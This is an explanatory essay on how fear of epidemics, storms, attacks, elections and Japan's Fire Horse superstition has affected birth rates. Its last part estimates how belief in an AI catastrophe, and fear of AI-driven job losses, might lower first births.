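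The size of the fall varied by place. According to *Zika virus outbreak*, births in the north-eastern state of Pernambuco, where doctors first detected the outbreak, were 27 per cent lower in November 2016 than in September 2015, before the warnings. Births in Brazil usually dip late in the year, so part of the difference is seasonal. Births fell by more than 20 per cent in the city of Belo Horizonte in early 2017, and by just over 5 per cent in Campinas, where a local official also blamed the country's recession.

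Coelho, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Can Zika Account for the Missing Babies?*, proposed that the virus itself reduced births, and suspected that it caused miscarriages too early to be recorded. In Rio de Janeiro, births between September and December 2016 were 15 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the drop closely followed the number of Zika cases 40 weeks before. Fear could have produced the same pattern, because the epidemic in Rio came at about the time of the warnings. In the north-east, however, the virus was spreading from the spring of 2015, so early miscarriages would have reduced births around the start of 2016. Births there fell abruptly only after the warnings had had nine months to take effect, which fits fear better than miscarriage.

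The average risk of a baby having congenital Zika syndrome was small. By 2024 Brazil had confirmed 1,380 cases in the north-east, according to *Exploring the Zika virus epidemic's association with fertility*, and about 800,000 babies are born in the region each year. Couples deciding in early 2016 whether to have a child could not have known how small the risk was, and it was much higher for a woman who caught the virus while pregnant. Postponing pregnancy offered nearly complete protection. Officials in Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador and Jamaica were among those who advised women to do so, as *Unintended Pregnancies in Brazil* describes.

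Not everyone could follow that advice. Diniz, Medeiros and Madeiro (2021), in *Abortion after the Zika virus epidemic in Northeast Brazil*, cite a 2016 survey in which 66 per cent of women in the region said they had avoided pregnancy during the epidemic. Births fell by far less than that, partly because many of these women would not have conceived anyway. Diniz and colleagues also point out that most pregnancies in poor areas of Brazil are unplanned and that abortion is illegal. A woman who feared the virus but lacked reliable contraception could still have a baby, so the fall in births understates how many women wanted to wait.

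### HIV and having children sooner

HIV was different because people could not expect to wait until it had passed. Before treatment became available, young adults in parts of southern and eastern Africa faced a high risk of early death for the foreseeable future. *Fertility Intentions and Use of Contraception among Monogamous Couples in Northern Malawi* describes two opposite responses. People who learn that they have the virus may want fewer children because they fear infecting a baby or leaving orphans, or they may hurry to have children because they fear developing AIDS before they reach the family size they want.

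The clearest evidence that some young people wanted to have children sooner because of an epidemic comes from southern Malawi. In a study published in 2011, Jenny Trinitapoli and Sara Yeatman asked about 2,000 people aged 15 to 25 to estimate how likely they were to be infected with HIV. Those who were unsure of their status wanted children sooner than those who were certain they did not have the virus. This is what one would expect if people thought they might die young, but the finding is about wishes rather than births, and people in established relationships may have been both less sure of their status and closer to parenthood.

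By contrast, people who knew they had HIV seem more often to have wanted to limit childbearing, as studies of individuals generally find. Rwanda introduced universal access to treatment in 2004. In 2010, women under 40 with HIV there were less likely than others to want more children, but about as likely to be pregnant or to have recently given birth, according to *Fertility and HIV following universal access to ART in Rwanda*.

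HIV lowered births overall. *Changes in Age-Specific Pregnancy Prevalence Proportions over the Covid-19 Pandemic* cites an estimate that total fertility falls by about 4 per cent where a tenth of people are infected. If the other nine tenths had as many children as before, those with the virus must have had about 40 per cent fewer. HIV makes it harder to conceive and leaves many women widowed, so this drop was not necessarily all by choice. Any rush to have children early was evidently too small to offset it. Intentions to have children also changed little when treatment made survival likely. *Effect of HIV status on fertility intention and contraceptive use among women* (Mumah, Ziraba and Sidze, 2014) compared surveys from nine African countries between 2004 and 2012, as treatment spread, and found that intentions were fairly stable in all but Rwanda, where they fell.

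### Waiting and completed family size

People postponed births most when the danger was to the baby, when it seemed likely to pass, and when they had the means to avoid pregnancy. Zika threatened babies and seemed temporary to almost everyone, but it was better-off women who had the means to avoid pregnancy. Waiting for a Covid-19 vaccine also fits this pattern, though that delay was shorter. People in the United States responded much less to the general alarm of spring 2020, and many secure couples elsewhere had a child early. Waiting offered no safety from HIV, and young Malawians who feared they might be infected wanted children sooner.

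No evidence so far shows that any of these episodes changed completed family size by much. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States had 66,000 fewer births than expected from August 2020 to September 2021. Even if couples never made up any of those births, the loss would be about one child per 1,000 women, since the country has about 65 million women of childbearing age. Kearney and Levine call the episode a minor, short-term disruption of a much longer decline.

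COVID-19 could reduce lifetime births more among women who were young during the pandemic. A 32-year-old mother who had her second child a year early probably still had the number of children she planned. A woman who was 20 in 2020 and met fewer people during the lockdowns may start a family later or not at all, but her lifetime number of children will not be known until about 2045, when she turns 45. The effect of Zika will be known sooner, since women who were 30 during the epidemic will turn 45 in about 2031.

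## Births after storms, attacks, elections and omens

Researchers can separate the effects of fear from those of physical harm somewhat more easily with storm warnings than with pandemics, because forecasters often warn places that the storm then misses. An unexpected election result or a year considered unlucky does no physical damage, so a change in births soon afterwards must come largely from people's expectations.

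### Storm warnings

Evans, Hu and Zhao (2007), in *The Fertility Effect of Catastrophe*, compared storm advisories with births in 47 American counties on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The weather service issues a *watch* when a storm may arrive and a *warning* when forecasters expect one, and it issues both for tropical storms and for hurricanes, which are stronger. For each month from 1995 to 2001, the researchers added up the time each county spent under each of these four kinds of advisory, then counted the births there 38 weeks later. They used advisories rather than landfalls because people empty the shops and board up their windows for a forecast storm even if it turns away.

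Each extra 24 hours of tropical storm watch, the mildest advisory, was associated with 2.1 per cent more births in the matching month, while each extra 24 hours of hurricane warning, the most severe, was associated with 2.2 per cent fewer. The average county had 746 births a month. A typical watch lasted just over half a day and a typical hurricane warning 1.1 days, so in an average county a watch was associated with about nine more births and a hurricane warning with about 18 fewer.

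Evans and colleagues think people spend watch days and warning days differently. During a watch, the official advice is mostly to stock up and follow the news, so couples stay at home and may not want to go out for contraceptives. During a warning, they are busy protecting the house and preparing to leave. Parents who expect months of repairs or an uncertain income may also put off having another child.

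The size of the fall suggests that disruption explains more of it than changes in family plans do. One day accounts for about 3.3 per cent of a month's conceptions, so the fall after 24 hours of hurricane warning is equivalent to two thirds of a day's conceptions. The loss may be closer to a full day's, because babies conceived on the same day are born over several weeks, and some are born outside the month in which the fall was measured. Couples who spent a day boarding up windows and evacuating could cause a loss of that size without changing their minds about having children.

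Nearly all of the change came from couples who already had a child, as did most of Europe's extra births in 2021. Evans and colleagues found weak evidence that hurricane warnings also lowered births by roughly 1 per cent over the following three or four years, but the effect faded by the fifth year. They treat this estimate as an upper limit, since later storms in the same county could have contributed to the fall. Their estimates also combine counties that the storm hit with those it missed, so some of the fall after hurricane warnings may come from damage.

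Damage seems to explain most of the fall in births after cyclones in Australia. Nguyen and Mitrou (2025), in *Fertility responses to tropical cyclones*, linked more than 100 cyclones to a survey that has followed Australians for 23 years, and compared each person's chance of having a newborn in years with and without a cyclone nearby. Births fell only after category 5 cyclones, the most severe, with winds of at least 199 km/h. Among people within 30 km of the eye, the chance of having a newborn fell by 3.75 percentage points from an average of about 5.6 per cent, and the effect weakened with distance.

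Births did not fall after category 4 cyclones, which suggests that fear alone was not responsible, since those storms are frightening too. Nguyen and Mitrou list a heightened sense of risk among the likely causes, along with damaged homes, stress, the deaths of children, fewer new couples and more separations. They found no fall in births among people who already had insurance. Insurance covers damage but does not make another cyclone less likely, so the fall in births may have had more to do with financial loss than with fear of another cyclone, although insured people probably differ in other ways too.

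Nguyen and Mitrou consider the loss permanent because they found no delayed effects. But they may have missed a gradual recovery, which would be hard to detect among the few Australians who have lived within 30 km of the eye of a category 5 cyclone.

### Bombings and air raids

On 19 April 1995 a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Rodgers, St. John and Coleman (2005) tracked births in Oklahoma's counties and, as Evans and colleagues report, found a rise in the area around the city nine months later.

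Berrebi and Ostwald (2014), in *Terrorism and fertility*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 170 countries between 1970 and 2007. They found that terrorist attacks lowered both the total fertility rate and the number of births per 1,000 people. A high birth rate might itself lead to terrorism, by increasing competition for scarce resources, so they also predicted each country's attacks from earlier attacks in neighbouring countries. This method relies on terrorist groups sharing tactics and shelter across borders. It also assumes that a neighbour's attacks affect births at home only by spreading terrorism. The result held, but that assumption is doubtful because bombings just over the border can frighten people or hurt trade even without attacks at home.

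The two findings are compatible, because a rise in births around one city would hardly change the American total that Berrebi and Ostwald used. Their result must also come largely from places with repeated attacks, since half of their yearly attack counts are zero and the highest is 727. They suggest that terrorism lowers births through stress and lost jobs, both of which become more likely when attacks continue for years. The Oklahoma bombing was a single attack, and the police had the bomber in custody within days, so couples there had less reason to expect a worse future.

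It is less clear why births would have risen. Evans and colleagues suggest that disasters which keep people at home raise births, while those that force an evacuation lower them. This explanation fits the storm advisories better than Oklahoma City, where most people could return to their normal routines the next day. Terror management theory would also predict a rise, but the experiments behind it have been hard to replicate.

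Inoue and Igarashi (2023), in *The far-reaching effects of bombing on fertility in mid-20th century Japan*, compared birth rates in 1935 and 1947 in the towns and villages around Osaka and Kobe. American bombers targeted only cities, so these places suffered no direct damage. Severe raids on a city within 15 km were associated with higher birth rates after the war, and minor raids with lower ones. Inoue and Igarashi used the bombers' flight paths to identify the effect of fear, and concluded that intense fear of air raids raised postwar births.

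Nearly all the babies of 1947 were conceived after the war had ended, so this does not mean that people had more children while they were frightened. Fear may have led couples to put off births in 1945 and have those babies in 1947. Inoue and Igarashi have data from only one year before the war and one after it, so they can't tell a delay like this from a lasting change in how many children people wanted. Families who fled the worst-hit cities may also have settled in nearby villages, and any young couples among them would have raised the birth rate there.

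### The election of 2016

Donald Trump's unexpected victory in November 2016 delighted his supporters and alarmed his opponents overnight, while their jobs, homes and health stayed the same. In *Partisan Fertility and Presidential Elections* (2022), Gordon Dahl, Runjing Lu and William Mullins used the election to test whether a change in people's outlook changes births. Births rose in Republican-leaning counties relative to Democratic-leaning ones, and the gap lasted. The shift equalled 1.2 to 2.2 per cent of the national fertility rate, or roughly 0.02 to 0.04 children per woman.

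As with births after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the change could have come from either group. Republicans may have had more children out of optimism, Democrats may have had fewer out of dismay, or both. Births to Hispanic women also fell relative to births to other women. Many Hispanic families had a specific reason to worry because Trump had campaigned on deporting immigrants, so their response may be weak evidence of how general gloom affects births. Policies that took effect later may also have widened the gap.

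Even so, this is better evidence than most that expectations about a country can change births, because the surprise came on a known date and the comparison uses recorded births rather than plans to have children. The effect was small, less than a tenth the size of the effect of a Japanese superstition about one year of the calendar.

### Japan's Fire Horse year

In the traditional Japanese calendar, which combines twelve animals with five elements, the year of the Fire Horse comes every 60 years, most recently in 1906, 1966 and 2026. According to a 17th-century story, women born in such a year are hot-tempered and cause their husbands' deaths. In *The Year of the Fire Horse* (2025), the sociologist Tōru Kikkawa traces the story's spread to popular books and puppet plays, including one about Yaoya Oshichi, a girl supposedly born in 1666 who started a fire to meet the man she loved.

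Japanese couples who did not believe the Fire Horse superstition still had reason to avoid having a daughter in 1966. Women born in 1906, the previous Fire Horse year, had trouble finding husbands in the 1920s, and some killed themselves. Other families might refuse a bride born in 1966 for the same reason. Nearly half of Japanese marriages were still arranged in the 1960s, so a prospective husband's family would usually learn a woman's birth year. Parents could not find out a baby's sex before birth, so to be sure of not having a Fire Horse daughter, they had to avoid having any child in 1966.

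Births in Japan fell by a quarter between 1965 and 1966, a Fire Horse year. The total fertility rate dropped from 2.14 to 1.58, according to the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute's *【1分解説】丙午年と少子化とは* (2026). Reiko Hayashi's *2026年の丙午（ひのえうま）に向けて* ("Towards the Fire Horse year of 2026", 2025) estimates how many babies would have been born without the Fire Horse superstition by drawing a straight line between the numbers of births in 1964 and 1968.

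| Year | Births | Hayashi's estimate without the superstition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,824,000 | 1,756,000 | +68,000 |
| 1966 | 1,361,000 | 1,794,000 | −433,000 |
| 1967 | 1,936,000 | 1,833,000 | +103,000 |
| All three years | 5,120,000 | 5,383,000 | −263,000 |

The extra births in 1965 and 1967 made up for about 40 per cent of those missing in 1966. Over the three years, births were 4.9 per cent below the estimate. Under Kikkawa's slightly different projection, the neighbouring years made up for half. The remaining births may have been delayed until 1968 or later, or may never have happened. Hayashi's method can't be used to tell which, because it treats 1968 as a normal year. If many couples had waited until then, the estimate would be too high and the loss would look larger than it was. Hayashi lists one earlier study, a 1993 book by Kenji Otani, that attributes the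 fall to changes in timing.

Couples could avoid a Fire Horse birth through contraception, an abortion or a false date on the birth record. Hayashi and Kikkawa disagree about how many used the last two. Hayashi calculates that there would have been 815,000 abortions and stillbirths in 1966, instead of 957,000, if they had made up their usual share of pregnancies. The extra 141,000 equal about a third of the missing births, which leaves two thirds to contraception. Kikkawa sees no evidence that abortions increased.

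Official counts of abortions fell steadily, from 843,000 in 1965 to 808,000 in 1966 and 747,000 in 1967. Hayashi argues that the number should have dropped much further in 1966 because there were so many fewer pregnancies. This assumes that the couples who avoided pregnancy that year would otherwise have had abortions as often as everyone else. Most were presumably putting off a baby they would have welcomed in any other year, so their waiting would not have reduced abortions. A third is therefore probably too high, and the figures are compatible with hardly any extra abortions.

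Hayashi also finds signs that some parents registered girls born in January 1966 as born in December 1965, and girls born in December 1966 as born in January 1967. The records for 1966 contain 107.6 boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. Kikkawa doubts that parents could have falsified the dates, since most women gave birth in hospital and had received an official pregnancy handbook months earlier. Even if false dates caused the whole imbalance, they would account for only about 16,000 girls, less than 4 per cent of the shortfall in births.

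Most couples, then, planned around 1966. First children made up a larger share of births that year than in any year since records began, so the missing babies were mainly second and later ones. Kikkawa estimates that more than 200,000 couples who already had a child used contraception to change when they had the next one. Midwives had prepared them for this by teaching couples since the 1950s to leave two or three years between births. For a mother with a one-year-old, avoiding 1966 meant having the next child slightly sooner or later than she otherwise would have.

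Newspapers, magazines and television discussed 1966 from 1964 on. Even coverage that urged people to ignore the superstition reminded them that others took it seriously. Many people born in 1906 were still alive, and older relatives warned young couples what would happen to a daughter born that year. Births also fell in 1966 among people of Japanese descent in California and Hawaii, according to a 1975 study by Kanae Kaku and Scott Matsumoto that Hayashi cites.

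In a government survey in September 1966, only 3.9 per cent of women said they didn't want to give birth in a Fire Horse year. Hayashi points out that this is close to the 4.9 per cent loss of births over three years, but one is a share of women and the other a share of births. Japan had roughly 27 million women of childbearing age, so the 433,000 births missing in 1966 equal less than 2 per cent of that number. A belief that influences only a few women in a hundred can reduce a year's births by a quarter if those women would otherwise have had a baby that year.

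### The Fire Horse in 2026

Before the year began, there was some reason to expect another fall in births. Hayashi cites a 2017 survey at a university in Hokkaido in which about 40 per cent of students knew of the superstition and 20 per cent were concerned about it. Only 84 students replied, but Hayashi did not rule out a fall of 20 per cent. Kikkawa predicted no such fall.

The figures so far support Kikkawa. Births to Japanese nationals in Japan rose by 1,379 to 320,458 in the first half of 2026, the first such increase in 11 years (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan's 1st-Half Births Rise for 1st Time in 11 Yrs*). A fall as steep as that of 1966 would have cut births by about 80,000. Births had fallen by more than 5 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 2.2 per cent in 2025 (Hoshino, 2026, *出生数はそろそろ下げ止まるのか*).

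The rise may not last the year. A broader preliminary count, which includes foreigners' babies and Japanese babies born abroad, was up 0.8 per cent for January to June in *Japan Births Edge Up in First Half of 2026* (2026). For January to September, it was down 0.3 per cent, at 523,304. Births from July to September were therefore about 2.3 per cent lower than a year earlier, similar to the decline in 2025. According to Japan Today's *No. of Japanese newborns rises for 1st time in 11 years* (2026), the full-year total is expected to be close to that of 2025, which was a record low of 671,270.

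These numbers don't rule out a small Fire Horse effect. More couples married in 2024 and 2025 than in the year before, which should have raised births in 2026, but a few of them may have decided to wait. The slower decline in births in 2025 might also be partly due to couples who hurried to have a child before 2026. If couples did wait, births should rise at least slightly in 2027, as they did in 1967.

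Comparing the last three Fire Horse years helps to show what gave the superstition its force in 1966.

| Year | Could couples see it coming? | How easily could they wait? | Did others urge them to? | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Yes | With difficulty, as reliable contraception was scarce | Probably, as the superstition was widespread | Researchers disagree about whether they dipped |
| 1966 | Yes | Easily, with contraception | Yes, relatives did, and the media discussed it constantly | 24 per cent below Hayashi's estimate |
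| 2026 | Yes | Easily, though mothers are older | Little sign of it | Up 0.4 per cent in the first half |

The date was equally clear each time, so a clear date alone does not determine how far births fall. In 1906 Japan had also just fought a war with Russia, so any dip in births is hard to attribute to the superstition. Some parents took other measures that year. In December parents registered 121 boys for every 100 girls, and Hayashi does not rule out that some killed newborn daughters.

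Contraception is at least as easy to obtain now as in 1966, so the most important change since then is probably in what couples expect other people to think of a daughter's birth year. Hayashi saw no media frenzy in the run-up to 2026. Most Japanese now choose their own spouses, and couples who doubt that anyone will hold the year against their daughter have no reason to wait. Waiting is also riskier now. Japanese women have their first child at about 31 on average, compared with about 26 in the 1960s, and a year's delay reduces the chance of having a child more at 38 than at 26.

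Unlike couples who feared the Fire Horse, couples who feared nuclear war in the 1950s had no date after which a child would be safe, and nothing suggests that their parents were telling them to wait. A hurricane warning has a clear end, but it passes in about a day, which leaves couples little to plan around. The Fire Horse year lasted long enough to affect couples' plans, but they could avoid having a child that year and still have all the children they wanted.

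## What this suggests about belief in AI catastrophe

As of December 2026, no published survey or study connects fear of an AI catastrophe with the number of children people have or plan to have. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI frightens them, and demographers have begun to write about AI and families, but nobody appears to have asked the same people about both their fear of AI and their plans for children. Any estimate therefore has to rely on evidence about older threats. How far that evidence applies depends on what people believe about AI and how firmly they believe it.

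### Fear of AI and belief in extinction

Many polls on AI measure general unease. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among people over 30, most of the rise came in the first two years. Among under-30s, who have most of their childbearing ahead of them, concern kept climbing, from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. But someone who dislikes chatbots in schools could give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die. In a survey from early 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 42 per cent expected AI to affect the United States badly over the next decade and 17 per cent expected it to do good, but neither answer shows whether a person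 expects extinction.

Polls that ask how concerned people are about human survival also produce high figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned in September that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 per cent were very concerned. But people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

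Fewer people expect extinction. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Some of the 17 per cent may have meant only that AI will be capable of it. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), written for the magazine The Argument, reports a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

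Many of these people don't seem to hold the belief very firmly. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Android Central (2025) reported the results under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, yet 61 per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of respondents held both opinions. AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but the overlap suggests that many had not thought the matter through.

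In Jain's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2 per cent did both. Voters may rank issues by what they think a government can do, so the belief could affect the lives of more than 2 per cent of people, though probably well below 27 per cent.

Concern about AI has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. American liberals already want fewer children than conservatives, for reasons unrelated to AI. A survey taken now would therefore probably find that people who fear AI want smaller families, even if the fear had no effect. The problem is smaller for the firmest believers,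 since the 17 per cent who were almost certain split evenly between Harris and Trump voters, according to Landymore.

### What parents and would-be parents say

The belief became much more visible in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote in a post that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out (Fortune, 2026). The post drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent.

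CNN then reported on parents' reactions in *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), which begins with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs. She was walking home from her children's school when she read the warnings on her phone and stopped walking. She knew the subject professionally, but said that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". Her story shows that the warnings reach people outside the technology industry and can upset them badly. It can't show an effect on births, since Kinder already has her children.

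People who haven't decided whether to have children have been arguing about it for longer on internet forums where many participants expect AI to overtake human abilities within years. In one discussion, someone who had always wanted children said they found the prospect distressing. They asked whether the children would suffer, whether the parents would be to blame for having them while knowing the danger, and whether a childhood without a future could be happy.

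Several parents forcefully rejected the last idea. They said young children enjoy books and games without thinking about what they will be doing at 40, so a short childhood can still be a good one. Others pointed out that parents have always had children who would eventually die, often young, and asked how the writer would feel if they stayed childless and no catastrophe came. One compared the forum's mood to climate anxiety and suspected that its members were frightening one another. A participant who had spent years working among the most pessimistic forecasters was expecting a child that year.

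The arguments against having children were mostly practical. Raising a child is hardest in the early years and most of the rewards come later, so a parent who expects disaster in two years would spend those years on pregnancy and night feeds. Some people also worried that a child would take time away from work on making AI safer. One parent decided against a second child after raising their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 30 per cent to above 70.

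Another participant objected to the comparison with earlier centuries, when parents had children despite smallpox. Suppose each of two children has a 50 per cent chance of growing up. If the dangers to them are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 75 per cent. If a single event would kill both, the chance is 50 per cent, and having more children does not raise it.

These people are few and chose to write about the subject, so we can't estimate a birth rate from their accounts. The accounts show that the belief leads some people to have fewer children and doesn't change others' decisions. They also give some support to one of the less established explanations for how fear affects births, the expectation of a short life, since some people gave that reason unprompted. One commenter doubted that the reasoning mattered, arguing that people do what they want and justify it afterwards.

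### AI compared with war, climate and disease

Five features did most to determine how people responded to earlier threats.

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemics | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon? | Within five years, many Americans thought in the 1950s | Under way, and worsening over decades | Already happening | Within about ten years, some leading researchers warn |
| Death, or a hard life afterwards? | Either, depending on where one lived | Mostly a harder life | Illness and lost income, or harm to the baby with Zika | Death for everyone in the extinction scenario, hardship in others |
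| Does a child add to the harm? | No | Yes, through emissions | Hardly | No |
| Does waiting help? | Only in a short crisis | No | Yes with Zika, no with HIV | Only if the danger will soon pass or become clearer |
| How many believe it? | Three quarters expected a world war in 1951 | Many, especially on the left | Nearly everyone during Covid-19 | About a quarter call extinction likely, but few rank AI high |

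The fear of AI catastrophe is closest in timing to the fear of world war in the 1950s, when Americans who expected one within five years were having more than three children each. Climate change is a poor comparison because a child born today would be middle-aged before many of its worst effects arrive, while an AI catastrophe around 2030 would come before that child started school.

The second feature has no exact precedent. Raschky and Wang thought that the prospect of surviving a nuclear war made couples more cautious than the prospect of death did, but extinction by AI would leave no survivors. Their theory also concerned only a few days, so it hardly applies to a belief held for years. Other fears about AI fall short of extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents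 acting on their own. The fear that a child will grow up under surveillance, or without any prospect of work, is more like climate anxiety, because it concerns the quality of the child's life.

Having a child doesn't make AI catastrophe or nuclear war more likely, so people who fear either have no reason to feel guilty that a child would add to the danger. Estimates of how much climate worry reduces births may therefore be too high for worry about AI. Among British adults, green habits predicted fewer births better than belief in a coming environmental disaster did, and guilt could explain part of the link with green habits.

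It is less clear whether waiting helps, because parents in Japan knew exactly when the Fire Horse year would end, and there is no such date for AI. A couple aged 27 who believe the next four or five years will decide whether a catastrophe happens could still reasonably wait, since the delay would only slightly reduce their chance of having a child, but a couple aged 38 could not. If the belief spreads, the first sign may well be later first births among people in their 20s, as happened with other forms of uncertainty. Many would have those children later if the danger passed. If the expected date kept moving back, some would postpone several times and end up with fewer children than they wanted.

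People hold the belief in AI catastrophe much as they held the fear of nuclear war in the 1980s, when over a third of American high school seniors expected annihilation in their lifetimes and the birth rate rose. People also see other threats to humanity. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Some people who now fear AI may have already expected the end of the world for another reason and made their family plans accordingly.

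Nuclear war is therefore the closest match to AI catastrophe on most of these features, and it is the threat with the least evidence of lower births.

### Fear of losing work to AI

Far more people expect AI to take jobs than expect to die because of it. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of American adults think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among under-30s the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent. The link between fear of job losses and births is also better documented. In past American downturns, each percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with about 1 per cent fewer births, and couples in Florence and Oslo planned fewer children after reading that jobs would become scarce.

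The computer scientist Subhash Kak makes the most dramatic version of the argument. He predicts that AI will take so many jobs that birth rates around the world will plummet, because people will hesitate to have children who are destined for unemployment (Mind Matters, 2025). The evidence on unemployment and births gives this argument only partial support, because it concerns the parents' jobs rather than the child's prospects. *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, fits that evidence better because it blames the unpredictable economy facing people in their prime childbearing years. However, the evidence comes from recessions, not from AI.

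The nearest thing to a test comes from studies of industrial robots. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) linked Swedish population registers for 1994–2017 with the number of robots in each industry. On average, people in industries that adopted more robots were about as likely as others to marry and have children. But where robots spread, workers with less education had fewer births, fewer marriages and more divorces, while highly educated workers did as well or better. The net effect was too small to explain much of Sweden's falling birth rate. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* found that in regions with mostly low-skilled or mostly high-skilled workers, more robots were associated with more births among younger women and fewer among older ones, which left total fertility roughly stable.

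AI may not repeat this pattern, because it can do office work as well as factory work. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, cites an IMF report that women and educated workers are more likely to hold jobs highly exposed to AI, although in many of those jobs AI may make workers more productive rather than replace them. If it did replace them, births could fall among graduates, whom robots had mostly not affected. Adserà does not estimate the total effect, and some possible effects would increase births. In a survey that Adserà describes, 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain estimated that within a decade machines could take over 39 per cent of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work, but only 28 per cent of the time they spend on care.

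So far, AI's damage to employment is narrow. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, find that employment in exposed occupations is falling only among younger workers, with only a slight effect on overall unemployment. But young workers are the people about to start families. A graduate who spends three years looking for a first secure job may move in with a partner later, and so have a first child later, even if they never think about human extinction.

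### How much first births might fall

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale for the fear of catastrophe. Let *h* be the first-birth rate of childless people who don't hold the belief, *p* the share who hold it strongly, and *r* the fraction by which it lowers their rate. The overall rate is then

*h* × (1 − *p*) + *h* × (1 − *r*) × *p* = *h* × (1 − *pr*),

so first births fall by *p* times *r*. With 10 per cent of people believing strongly and a reduction of 16 per cent, the fall is 0.10 × 0.16, or 1.6 per cent.

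| Strong believers among childless people | Their first-birth rate falls by 7% | By 16% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% fewer first births | 1.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 15% |

The two shares are assumptions, chosen to fall on either side of the 17 and 27 per cent in the polls. The 7 per cent reduction is the German estimate for people very concerned about the environment, and could be due to chance. The 16 per cent is the other German estimate, for childless people who worried a lot about climate change. It is also the drop in the yearly odds of a first birth for each point of pessimism in the Dutch panel. The 50 per cent is an assumption about people who are nearly sure the world will end soon, and no study supports it. The only larger figure, the 60 per cent drop among some British women when climate news was heavy, is too doubtful to rely on.

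First births make up roughly four in ten births in a country such as the United States. If the belief reduced only first births, total births would fall by about 0.3 to 6 per cent across the table's six cases, and by about 1.9 per cent in the middle estimate with 30 per cent believers.

Birth rates often change that much without any new fear. According to Matysiak and colleagues, Sweden's total fertility rate fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024, an average of 2.3 per cent a year. It fell by 10 per cent in 2022 alone. A belief that took three years to spread and lowered births by 1.9 per cent in all would add about 0.6 per cent a year to the decline, which nobody would notice in national totals. Only the most extreme case would stand out. If the old relationship between unemployment and births held, a rise in unemployment of two percentage points would lower births about as much as 30 per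 cent of people believing strongly and cutting their first-birth rate by 16 per cent.

The formula treats people as deciding alone. If 30 per cent of people hold the belief and couples form at random, at least one partner holds it in 51 per cent of couples, and both do in 9 per cent. If one believing partner is enough to lower a couple's chance of a child by 16 per cent, first births would fall by 8 per cent. If both partners must believe, the fall would be 1.4 per cent. Partners tend to share opinions, which narrows the gap between these results.

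The reductions of 7 and 16 per cent may overstate the effect of believing in AI catastrophe, because politics and a general tendency to worry could explain part of both. If only the 2 per cent of voters who expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues changed their behaviour, first births would fall by just 1 per cent even if that group's first-birth rate halved.

### Why older threats may be a poor guide

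No one in those panels said they expected to be dead by 2030. About 60 per cent of the young Germans were "very concerned" about the environment, and an answer that common can't represent a belief that overturns people's lives. Estimating the effect of near-certain extinction from their answers is like estimating the effect of a terminal diagnosis from people who worry about their health. Someone who was sure of a catastrophe in four years might well not have a child.

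Earlier threats also lacked some of what makes this one persuasive. In the 1950s the danger seemed near, but many Americans expected to live through a war. In the 1980s teenagers expected annihilation at some unknown point in their lifetimes. Scientists agree about climate change, but very few say it will kill everyone. Now some of the people building AI say extinction is possible within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Anadolu Agency, about half of Americans think AI leaders who give such warnings mean them, and 26 per cent think the warnings are marketing.

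Couples can also delay having children more easily now than during the baby boom, and far fewer people would criticise them for having none. A married woman who feared war in 1951 had no contraceptive pill and faced strong expectations that she would have children. If many couples today are already close to deciding against a child, a modest fear could dissuade more of them than a stronger fear did then.

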